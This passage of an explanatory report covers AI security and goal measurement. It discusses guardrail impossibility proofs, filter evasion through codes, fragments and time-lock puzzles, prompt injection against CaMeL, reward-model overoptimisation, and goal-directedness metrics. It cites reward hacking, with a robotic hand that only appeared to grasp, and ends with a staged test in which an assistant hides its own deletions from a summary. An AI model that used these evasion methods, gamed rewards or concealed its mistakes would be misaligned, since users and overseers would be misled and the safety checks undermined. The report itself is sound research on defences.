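Governments may also act on a single jailbreak without waiting for a success rate. According to Anthropic, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the government learned of their report, it issued an export control directive on 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release.

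But even one example requires a success criterion. In SecurityWeek, Kovacs describes another claimed bypass of Fable 5. Anthropic examined the researcher's examples and replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Logs can settle whether the model produced a given output, but whether obtaining public information counts as a jailbreak depends on the definition, and Anthropic was applying its own definition to an attack on its own model.

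## What can be proved about an AI system's security

Tests can find a jailbreak, but they can't show that none exists. A mathematical proof could, if the claim about the system is precise enough. Proofs can also show that a certain kind of protection is impossible.

In June 2026, NIST publicised a proof of such a limit by Apostol Vassilev, first author on its catalogue of attacks. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2026) extends a famous theorem about mathematics to AI and concludes that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. If he is right, attackers can jailbreak every chatbot and agent, however well its developer protects it.

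### Vassilev's theorem

The theorem uses a few definitions:

- A *policy* $\Pi$ determines which prompts are unacceptable, and $\Gamma_\Pi$ is the set of prompts that it deems unacceptable and blocks.
- *Alignment* means processing the acceptable prompts and blocking the others. This is narrower than goal alignment, because it concerns only which prompts get through. *Security* means withstanding attacks that try to force the system out of alignment.
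- A *checker* $C(T,p)$ is a program that takes a statement $T$ and a proposed proof $p$. It returns 1 if $T$ is true and $p$ proves it. Vassilev treats all guardrails, such as filters and classifiers, as checkers.

According to the theorem, every checker has some true statement $T$ that it can never confirm, meaning that $C(T,p)\neq 1$ for every proof $p$. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some truths unprovable. Vassilev follows a 1974 version by Gregory Chaitin that concerns the length of computer programs. A very short program can output "ab" a million times, but a long string of random letters can usually be output only by a program about as long as the string itself.

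The proof in Vassilev's preprint goes as follows:

1. $\Gamma_\Pi$ is infinite, because an attacker can always make an unacceptable prompt longer, for example by putting a question about the weather in front of it.
2. Choose a large number $n$. For each prompt $x$, let $T$ be the statement "every program that outputs $x$ is more than $n$ bits long".
3. Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since $\Gamma_\Pi$ is infinite, $T$ is true for infinitely many of its prompts.
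4. Now write a program that searches through every prompt in $\Gamma_\Pi$ and every possible proof. It outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of $T$.
5. This search program is short. Only the number $n$ varies, and writing down $n$ takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, or 20 bits if $n$ is a million. For large enough $n$, the whole program has fewer than $n$ bits.
6. Suppose the search outputs a prompt $x$. The checker has then accepted a proof that no program this short outputs $x$, but this program just did. A checker that accepts only truths can't do that, so the search never succeeds. $T$ is true for infinitely many prompts, and the checker can't confirm it for any of them.

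### Does a harmful prompt get through?

Vassilev infers that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The proof seems to have no published reply, so the objection that follows is this report's own.

The truth that the checker can't confirm is about how long a program must be to output $x$, and a filter can block $x$ without confirming it. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt containing the letter q blocks infinitely many prompts for which it can't confirm that $T$ is true.

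Before the proof, Vassilev gives a different example of $T$, the statement that $x$ is an adversarial prompt which the policy deems unacceptable. The conclusion would be much more plausible if the proof showed that a checker can't always confirm *this* statement, but the proof is about program length, not harmfulness. The search in step 4 could go through all strings instead of $\Gamma_\Pi$ and lead to the same contradiction. Also, $\Gamma_\Pi$ contains only prompts that the policy blocks, so none of the prompts in the proof has evaded the policy.

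Vassilev's theorem does not imply that every filter lets something harmful through. The theorem is also true of a filter whose only rule is to refuse everything, and no adversarial prompt gets past that filter.

A filter that refuses everything is useless, and it isn't aligned in Vassilev's sense because it blocks acceptable prompts. The intended claim may be that no filter can both block every harmful prompt and pass every harmless one. This is true for some policies, but it needs a different proof.

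### Prompts of limited length

Real models accept only prompts that fit in their context window, the amount of text they can process at once. The number of possible prompts is therefore finite, so step 3 no longer works as it stands. Vassilev has a separate theorem for this case and considers two possibilities.

One possibility is that programs of $n$ bits or fewer can output every unacceptable prompt, which makes $T$ false for all those prompts. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker accepts no proof of $T$. But the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't confirm, and failing to confirm a false one isn't a limitation.

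If $T$ is instead true for at least one prompt, the search argument can work only if the search program, including the checker, is shorter than $n$ bits. $n$ can't be arbitrarily large, because a program can output any prompt by containing it. Even where the argument works, the truth that can't be confirmed is about program length, so the same objection applies.

If the number of possible prompts is finite, a list of all the unacceptable ones would be a perfect filter. Nobody could write that list, because even with only 26 letters and a space there are about $10^{143}$ possible prompts of 100 characters. Vassilev is right that no organisation could test every prompt. He also notes that there are far fewer guardrails than possible adversarial prompts, but this matters less than it seems, because a single rule can cover any number of prompts.

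### Policies that no filter can enforce exactly

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove a limit on filtering harmful text. They call a filter *exact* if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. For a model that can produce any finite string, an exact filter exists if and only if the policy is *decidable*, meaning that some program can correctly determine whether any given output is forbidden. A ban on listed phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that do something harmful generally isn't.

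To see why, suppose a filter could always tell whether a program will delete the user's files. For any program A, we could write a new program that simulates A and then deletes the files. The new program deletes the files only if A eventually finishes. The filter could therefore tell whether any given program will finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

For a policy like this, every filter that blocks all forbidden outputs also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) has a similar result for guardrails that decide whether to run a program, and adds that no finite blacklist can catch every dangerous program. A blacklist names programs one by one, and there are infinitely many ways to write a program that does the same harm. This limit on blacklists may be the closest true claim to Vassilev's conclusion.

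Under these results, a filter can still make few mistakes in practice, because its infinitely many errors can all be on outputs that almost never occur. Amer and colleagues prove that for any pattern of use, some filter blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks less than, say, 1% of what the model produces. It passes a finite list of common harmless outputs and blocks everything else. However, for an undecidable policy there is no general method for deciding which outputs belong on the list.

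### Models that keep a bad component

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, study a model with no separate filter. They treat the distribution of its outputs as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

$$\mathbb{P}=\alpha\,\mathbb{P}_-+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+$$

The weight $\alpha$ of the bad component can be tiny, but it must be greater than zero. Each sentence has a behaviour score between −1 and 1, and the bad component's average score must be at or below some negative number $\gamma$ for every prompt. The two components must also be distinguishable, which means that when the next sentence is drawn from the bad component, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the bad component to its probability under the good one must exceed $\beta$ on average.

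An attacker can then write a prompt in the style of the bad component. Each sentence multiplies the odds that the model is in its bad mode by roughly $e^\beta$. Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\ln 4\right)$$

sentences can bring the whole model's average score below $\gamma+\epsilon$.

For example, let $\ln(1/\alpha)=20$ and $\beta=10$, both within the ranges estimated for Meta's Llama models. The bad component then has a weight of about one in 500 million. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the formula gives 2.6, so three sentences are enough. If the developer generated 1,000 answers each time and released only the best behaved, the attacker would need just 0.7 more sentences.

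In an experiment on Llama 2 13B Chat, prompts of this kind made the model misbehave after roughly the predicted number of sentences. But nobody can extract a model's real components, so Wolf and colleagues substituted a model they had trained to behave badly. Experiments would have to show whether a current model contains a component that behaves badly after *every* prompt. A limit on prompt length, or a filter that recognises such prompts, could also stop the attack without contradicting the theorem.

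### Codes, fragments and puzzles

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider filters on outputs of limited length, where the halting argument doesn't strictly apply. They make three assumptions:

- The model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code the user asks for.
- The filter doesn't know which codes the user can reverse.
- A forbidden text in code is just as forbidden as the original, if the user can decode it.

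Any harmless sentence might then be a coded version of a forbidden one. For example, "The weather is fine" could stand for a step in making a weapon. The filter must therefore block either every output or none.

This depends heavily on the assumption that a text must be forbidden if it could contain a code. A filter could reasonably pass a weather report if nobody had asked for a code. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that attackers usually don't know in advance what the model will say, so they would need a general method such as encryption. Encrypted text tends to look like gibberish, which a filter can refuse.

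In the other attack, which is harder to dismiss, a user asks for several ordinary pieces of software in separate conversations and combines them into ransomware. A filter would miss this even if it judged each output correctly.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines how much computation a filter needs. Its main result relies on *time-lock puzzles*, which are quick to set but take a long sequence of steps to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

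Many word choices in an innocent prompt are effectively random. An attacker can replace that randomness with an encrypted instruction and a puzzle that hides the key. The model recovers the hidden data from the wording, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, and without the solution it can't tell the prompt from an innocent one.

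The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist and that innocent prompts vary enough to hide one. It also requires a model built to look for hidden puzzles, which Ball and colleagues admit is contrived. So they prove only that some models can defeat every fast filter.

They have a similar result for output filters, which holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. But this result also uses a contrived standard of harm, in which a text counts as harmful because of the puzzle hidden inside it. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. That conclusion is too strong for ordinary models, but it is a good reason not to buy a model from someone untrustworthy and rely on a filter that uses little compute to contain it.

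### Security by design

Controlling what a system does is often easier than judging what a text means. Amer and colleagues compare a filter, which must decide in advance whether a program is harmful, with a monitor that watches the program run. If the harmful actions are on a list, and the monitor can see and stop every action, it makes no mistakes, because it can stop the program just before a listed action without having to predict anything. The monitor loses this advantage when the harm lies in the text itself, because it must then judge the text before delivering it.

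CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and co-authors presented in 2025, applies this approach to prompt injection. *CaMeLoT* (2026) builds on CaMeL and describes its main parts. Suppose the user asks the email assistant to send last month's invoices to the accountant whose address is in Anna's latest message.

1. A *privileged* model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program: find Anna's message, extract the address, find the invoices, send them.
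2. A *quarantined* model reads Anna's message and returns the address. It has no access to tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its *capabilities*, which record where the value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks these labels against a written policy and allows or denies the action.

Instructions that an attacker plants in Anna's message can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model never reads them. They can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of the accountant's. The labels are meant to catch this substitution, and if the policy lets invoices go only to people permitted to read them, the interpreter won't send them to the attacker.

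The system therefore guarantees that untrusted text can't add steps to the plan and that no value reaches a tool unless the policy allows it. This holds however cleverly the attacker writes, and even if both models are easy to fool, as long as the software works as designed and the user's request is genuine.

This guarantee doesn't stop an attacker from changing the content of a value. A malicious email could make the assistant leave an urgent message out of its summary, as participants in the public competition tried to do, and a policy on sending mail wouldn't prevent that. If the plan forwards a message only when the quarantined model classifies it as urgent, the sender can also influence whether the message is forwarded. A poorly written policy may permit the transfer an attacker wants. CaMeL also treats the user as trusted, so it doesn't defend against jailbreaks.

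The design also makes some tasks harder. A request such as "do whatever Anna's email asks" is difficult to plan without reading the email, but basing the plan on the email would remove the protection. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that on the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL stops nearly all prompt injections while completing tasks about as well as before. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest and the gain in security over several simpler defences as substantial. These results come from one benchmark, so unlike the guarantee, they may not hold for other tasks.

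### What still needs estimating

Developers can prove a security claim if they can state the property exactly and control everything it depends on. They can prove that a filter blocks every output with a listed phrase, that an email can't add a step to CaMeL's plan, or, with randomized smoothing, that no sufficiently small change to an image alters the classifier's answer. Even then, the proof covers only a mathematical model of the system, which is why the Spectre leak was possible despite the proof about the seL4 kernel.

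Testers can't prove in the same way that a chatbot never helps with a crime, because whether it helps depends on meaning and on what the user does next. Amer and colleagues recommend replacing such a requirement with a tolerated error rate under a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary. Testers can then estimate the chatbot's error rate under those conditions.

The requirement has to include the adversary, because a system with a low error rate in ordinary use can still have a large expected loss. Suppose that one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker, who succeeds 2% of the time and does $1 million of damage each time. The expected loss is at least 0.001 × 0.02 × $1,000,000 = $20 per use, even if the filter almost never makes a mistake with other users.

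Estimates also go out of date, which is the better argument for the continuous monitoring that NIST recommends. Vassilev proposes that organisations keep searching for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new exploit take more resources than attackers have. The case for these measures doesn't depend on his theorem, because even if a perfect filter existed in principle, developers would still have to find the mistakes in their own filters, and attackers would still be looking for them.

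It is hard to tell when a developer has reached that aim, because estimates of a jailbreak's cost depend heavily on the assumed attacker. Monitoring also faces practical obstacles. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems* lists logs scattered across systems, a lack of widely accepted standards for monitoring tools, few ways to share information about incidents, and too few specialists.

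## Formal measures of what goal a system pursues

A system that resists every attack may still pursue the wrong goal. To measure whether it does, researchers need a mathematical description of a goal, and most use a *reward function*, which assigns a number to everything that can happen. In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions.

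Developers usually can't write down a reward function for what users really want, so they train a *reward model* on people's judgements, such as which of two answers is better. The learned reward is a *proxy* for the true one, and the problem is to measure how far apart the two are when the true one isn't available for direct comparison.

### Two wrong rewards for an email assistant

Suppose an email assistant can do three things with an important message: archive it, flag it for the user or draft a reply. The table gives the true value of each action and its reward under two proxies, one that rewards caution too much and one that rewards a tidy inbox too much.

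| | Archive | Flag | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Cautious proxy | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tidy proxy | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Both proxies have a correlation of 0.5 with the true values. Subtracting the average of 1 from every number gives (−1, 0, 1) for the true values, (−1, 1, 0) for the cautious proxy and (0, −1, 1) for the tidy proxy. The products of the true values and either proxy's values add up to 1, and dividing by 2, the sum of squares of each list, gives 0.5.

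But an assistant that follows the cautious proxy flags the message and gets a value of 1 when it could have got 2. This loss of 1 is its *regret*. An assistant that follows the tidy proxy drafts a reply and has a regret of 0.

The tidy proxy gives a good result only if the reply is available. If the user switches off drafting, the tidy assistant archives the message, which is the worst option, while the cautious one makes the best remaining choice. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar example to criticize the usual way of evaluating a learned reward, which is to train a policy on it and observe what the policy does. A wrong reward can pass this test, and bad training can make a correct reward fail it.

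### Distances between reward functions

Gleave and colleagues compare the reward functions directly, without training a policy. Their measure is the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). Before comparing two rewards, it removes three differences that never change which policy is best:

- Scale. Doubling every reward changes nothing about what to do.
- Constant shifts, such as adding 5 to every reward.
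- *Potential shaping*, which pays the system for progress and charges it for moving back.

In symbols, shaping turns a reward $R(s,a,s')$, for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in state $s'$, into

$$R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here $\Phi$ can be any score for states, and $\gamma$, a little below 1, is the discount on later rewards. Over a long run, each later state's score is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. Only $-\Phi$ of the starting state remains, which the system can't influence.

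EPIC replaces each reward with a standard version in which any $\Phi$ cancels, and then computes

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two standard versions. The distance is 0 for rewards that agree perfectly and 1 for exact opposites. When rewards depend only on the state reached, as in the email example, $\rho$ is simply the correlation between the original rewards, as *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows. With equal weight on the three outcomes, both proxies are therefore at a distance of 0.5 from the truth.

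Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the regret of the best policy for the proxy, even in an environment that nobody has tried. Their bound is the distance multiplied by

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the size of the true reward. $K$ is large if the best policies often go where the tester's sample of transitions seldom does. If the sample covers everything equally, the proof guarantees only that $K$ is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 40,000 for 100 states and four actions. So the theorem shows that regret disappears as the distance approaches zero, but it says very little about a distance of 0.1.

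*STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of measures from Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), also ignores a difference that EPIC counts. If an action has two equally likely results, a reward of 10 for one and 0 for the other has the same average as a reward of 5 for each. EPIC treats these rewards as different, so it can assign a nonzero distance to rewards that rank all policies identically. A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

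STARC also has a stronger guarantee. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true reward that a policy $\pi$ collects on average. If the proxy rates a new policy at least as highly as the old one, then

$$J(\pi_{\text{old}})-J(\pi_{\text{new}})\ \le\ U\times\big(\max J-\min J\big)\times d$$

where $d$ is the STARC distance and $U$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the two rewards. The bracket is the difference between the best and worst possible policies, so the inequality limits the share of the available reward that the system can lose. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form, under which some change that the proxy approves loses at least a certain multiple of $d$. A small distance is thus both sufficient and necessary for low regret in the worst case.

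This measure covers every change that doesn't lower the proxy score, including changes that stop short of the proxy's optimal policy. By this measure, the two email proxies are equally bad. The tidy proxy gives archiving 1 point, the same as the average for a coin toss between flagging and replying. Archiving is truly worth 0 and the coin toss 1.5, so switching from the coin toss to archiving would lose 1.5 without lowering the proxy score. The cautious proxy gives replying the same score as a coin toss between archiving and flagging, but replying is truly worth 2 and the coin toss 0.5. The worst loss is again 1.5, out of a possible 2. A developer who always stops training before it reaches the proxy's optimum should care more about this worst loss than about the regret of 0 or 1.

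In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, EPIC had a correlation of 0.78 with regret, and a STARC measure built in the same way had a correlation of 0.86. The measures are much harder to use in larger environments. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between a reward and a shaped version of itself. The true distance is zero, but the estimate was about 0.9, compared with 1.7 for the opposite reward. The estimates put the rewards in the right order, but a researcher could not tell from an estimate of 0.9 whether an unfamiliar reward model was harmless.

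### Small errors that an optimiser finds

A learned reward can do well on a test set and still lead a system to choose a bad action. For example, if 1,000 possible actions have true values between 0 and 1, a reward model might score 999 of them perfectly and give a score of 2 to one worthless action. Its average error is only 0.002, but a system that maximises this reward picks the worthless action every time.

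According to Skalse and colleagues, the general problem is that a test set measures the reward's accuracy only on the kind of behaviour it contains, and optimising the reward changes the system's behaviour. Optimisation selects for high scores, so it tends to find errors that overstate the value of something, much as an attacker looks for the rare inputs that random testing misses.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how much damage is done by optimising language models too strongly against a proxy reward. Human judgements were too expensive at the scale they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies and recorded how the gold model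 scored the results.

One of their methods of optimisation was *best-of-n*, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The other was reinforcement learning. As optimisation went on, the gold reward first rose and then fell, even while the proxy's score kept rising, which is Goodhart's law in a form one can plot. These formulas fitted the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

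$R$ is the gain in gold reward, and $d$, the square root of the *KL divergence*, measures how far the model has moved from where it started. The KL divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For best-of-n, it is $\log n-(n-1)/n$.

With made-up values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the gain under best-of-n peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)=2$, or picking from about 150 answers. With 60,000 answers, a third of that peak gain is lost. With about 24 million, the gold reward returns to its starting value, and beyond that the optimised model is worse than the original.

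Gao and colleagues link $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to different faults in the proxy. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, optimization partly selects answers whose noise happens to be high. When the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of the gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward. This noise lowers $\alpha$ but can't make the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall, and so most of $\beta$, to patterns that stop holding. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

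The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a lower $\beta$, and more data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Distances aren't comparable between best-of-n and reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning moves the model much further for the same gain. A limit on $d$ that is safe for one method may therefore be pointless for the other.

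Later work has found a similar curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. The formula for reinforcement learning also fit these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. In their theoretical model, true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the gain from $M$ comparisons is at most

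$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is now the allowed KL divergence and $p$ is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. If $p=1$, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the data's part of this limit by only about 8%. Aouad and colleagues report that a law of this shape explains 97–99% of the variation in their experiments. A developer would therefore do well to let $K$ grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. More optimisation than that can't raise the limit, and it risks the fall that Gao and colleagues measured.

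All these curves depend on a gold standard that the experimenters can consult as often as they like. A real developer has to ask people again about the optimised model's answers, and people make mistakes. Gao and colleagues mention a case in which human judges served as the gold standard and wrongly rewarded a robotic hand that had learned only to *appear* to grasp a ball.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

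Even a perfect reward function would describe only what the developer trained the system to do. The system may have learned a different goal, as the email assistant did when it learned to pursue an empty inbox. Some researchers therefore start from the system's behaviour and ask how strongly it suggests a particular goal.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict what it does. Their score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), measures how much better they can predict the system's choices by assuming it pursues a given goal than by treating all options as equally likely. The goal-based forecast assumes that the system pursues the goal with some level of skill and is otherwise as random as possible. They use whichever level of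 skill predicts best, so a clumsy system can still count as having a goal.

For a single decision $D$ among $m$ options in situation $S$, it is

$$\text{MEG}=\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2\pi_r(D\mid S)\big]-\log_2\frac{1}{m}$$

where $\pi_r$ is the forecast for skill level $r$. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, but with base 2 the score comes out in bits.

Their example is a mouse that can turn towards a piece of cheese or away from it. Suppose it turns towards the cheese 90% of the time. The best forecast based on the goal "get the cheese" gives 90% to that direction, and its average log-probability is

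$$0.9\log_2 0.9+0.1\log_2 0.1\approx-0.47$$

The chance forecast has $\log_2 0.5=-1$, so the difference is about 0.53 bits. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 1 bit, one that finds it 80% of the time scores 0.28, and one that turns at random scores 0.

These bits measure evidence. If the mouse makes 20 independent choices, the expected evidence adds up to about 10.6 bits, or odds of roughly 1,600 to one in favour of the goal over pure chance. The score doesn't change if we double the value of the cheese, and it is always zero for a goal the system can't affect. It also doesn't show direction, so a mouse that *avoids* the cheese 90% of the time scores 0.53 as well. A tester who wants to tell a loyal assistant from a saboteur has to add a minus sign for results worse than chance.

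When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search through many candidate goals and report the highest score. They tried this on a small grid where an agent is rewarded for reaching a goal region and avoiding a cliff. As they enlarged the region, the score for the designers' goal fell, because success at an easy task is weak evidence that the agent is pursuing it. But the agent always went to the nearest squares of the region, and a narrower goal covering only those squares predicted its behaviour better, even though the agent was optimal for the designers' goal.

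MEG also does not reliably distinguish ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an assistant can affect a user's satisfaction only through the state of the inbox, its MEG score for the inbox must be at least as high as its score for satisfaction. A high score for an empty inbox would therefore not show that the assistant pursues an empty inbox for its own sake.

The result depends heavily on which variables the tester looks at. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation looks perfectly goal-directed if its own actions can count as the goal, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would be useless. The score may be misleadingly low if the tester leaves out the variable that the system's goal depends on. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises this definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

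That conclusion seems right about goal-directedness as a property of the system alone. But MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. A robustness score is likewise relative to a threat model, and people find it useful when the threat model is reported with it. The practical limits are more serious, because computing MEG requires running various policies in the system's environment, which may be infeasible when the environment is large. The published experiments used a grid of 40 squares.

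### How hard language models try

A low score can also mean that a system isn't able to do better. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate trying from ability. They define goal-directedness as

$$\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of its abilities}-\text{random result}}$$

A model that performs at random scores 0, and one that uses all its ability scores 1, even if it does the task badly.

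Everitt and colleagues gave models tasks involving three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. In one task, a model must build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. The researchers first had each model estimate the height of one block as a separate task, then used its errors to simulate how high a tower it should be able to build. If random choice gives 15 cm, the simulation predicts 17 cm and the model builds 16 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.5.

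Other tasks required two towers of nearly equal height. In some of these, a fifth of the model's actions went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia interrupted its work.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, all long since superseded. None was clearly fully goal-directed on the tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when the measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but didn't make it fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score.

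The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and the order mostly held in a test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. This is some evidence that the score captures a stable trait, although every task involved stacking blocks. The scores may also reflect other goals the models were pursuing, since developers often train models to be brief and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block 20 times. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim to measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt.

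A system can score high on goal-directedness without being aligned. Everitt and colleagues point out that a system has to be quite goal-directed before it will use unethical means to a distant end, and that many ethical principles limit how far a system should pursue a goal. For example, an assistant told to collect overdue payments should try hard to collect them, but it shouldn't forge a court order to do so.

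### A driver's test for values

MEG and related metrics measure how strongly a system pursues a goal. A user may instead want to know whether the system's values are acceptable, preferably without a long period of observation. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) proposes a short set of questions, similar to a driver's test, that would verify an agent's alignment with a person's values.

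A few questions could be enough to check whether a system's goal matches its user's. Suppose an email assistant's decisions depend only on the minutes it saves the user and the messages it loses, and it always trades them at the same rate. The user would accept one lost message to save more than 10 minutes but not to save less than 5, and no trade-off in between ever comes up. The assistant is asked whether it would lose a message to save 5 minutes, and whether it would do so to save 10. If it answers no and then yes, its rate lies between 5 and 10 minutes per message, and it will make every decision as the user wishes, however many it faces.

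Brown and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a constant number of queries can verify alignment across an infinite set of test environments. They analyse exact verification for rational agents, which always choose what is best by their own reward function. They study both idealised humans with an explicit reward function and humans whose values are implicit. For approximate verification, they propose tests for grid worlds and a simulated driving task.

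The test in the email example works only if the assistant cares about just two things. If it also values an empty inbox, it may give both correct answers and still archive a message when doing so saves nobody any time. The test also assumes that the assistant answers as it would act. Without such assumptions, exact verification requires checking the policy in every possible state. According to *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024), this is often impossible for tasks such as driving.

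### Goals that nobody has written down

EPIC and STARC require the true reward for comparison, but developers who had it would have little need for a proxy. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that the true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks, and they suggest two workarounds.

One approach is to build a good reference reward once, at some expense, and compare other reward models with it. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the reference is within 0.05 of the true reward and a new reward model is within 0.10 of the reference, the new model is within 0.15 of the true reward. Someone must still establish the 0.05 bound by asking people enough questions.

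The other is to train many reward models with different methods or data and see which ones agree. Gleave and colleagues expect larger clusters of agreeing models to be right more often. That is reasonable if the models err independently, but models that learn from the same raters may all learn the same mistake. If the robotic hand fooled every rater, the largest cluster would be wrong.

### Many goals that fit the same behaviour

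When drafting is switched on, the tidy assistant and a perfectly aligned one both reply to the message, so nobody could tell them apart by watching. More generally, many rewards make the same behaviour optimal, and for any behaviour one can invent a goal that it serves perfectly.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because two rewards that differ only in the ways STARC removes rank every policy identically in that environment. To deal with the rest, MacDermott and colleagues exclude the system's own actions from the variables used to define a goal, and note that one could instead penalise complicated goals. This rules out absurd explanations, but not simple, plausible ones such as wanting a tidy inbox.

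Changing the situation is more informative. When drafting is switched off, the tidy assistant can be identified because it archives where an aligned one would flag. Following earlier work, MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such interventions may separate true goals, which keep predicting behaviour when circumstances change, from spurious ones that happened to fit. MEG doesn't do this yet. It describes behaviour only in the situations the system meets, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different situations.

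Testers can't try every situation, and a capable system may detect which ones are tests. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems improve, because a system with the wrong goal may behave helpfully when doing so serves that goal. Distances between rewards don't solve this problem, because they compare the rewards that developers train with, and a trained system may have learned to pursue a different goal.

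One response is to look for the goal inside the system. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that someone who understood the algorithm in a neural network might be able to identify which variables it is trying to control, and that the answer would also hold outside the test. They describe this research as still at an early stage. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* questions whether it would settle what goal a system has, because whoever searches a network for goals must first decide what would count as one. For now, most evidence about the goals of large language models comes from counting how often they misbehave in staged situations. Nobody has to write the goal down for this, but someone must still decide what counts as misbehaviour.

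## Rates of misconduct in staged tests

Suppose the email assistant has deleted three customer messages by mistake, and its user asks for a summary of the week. A tester can stage this situation a hundred times and count how often the summary omits the deletions. If it omits them in eight runs, the assistant's rate of misconduct in this test is 8%.

A staged test puts the assistant in a situation where misconduct would be easy or useful, to see what it does. No one attacks the assistant or asks it to misbehave.

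### Covert actions before and after training

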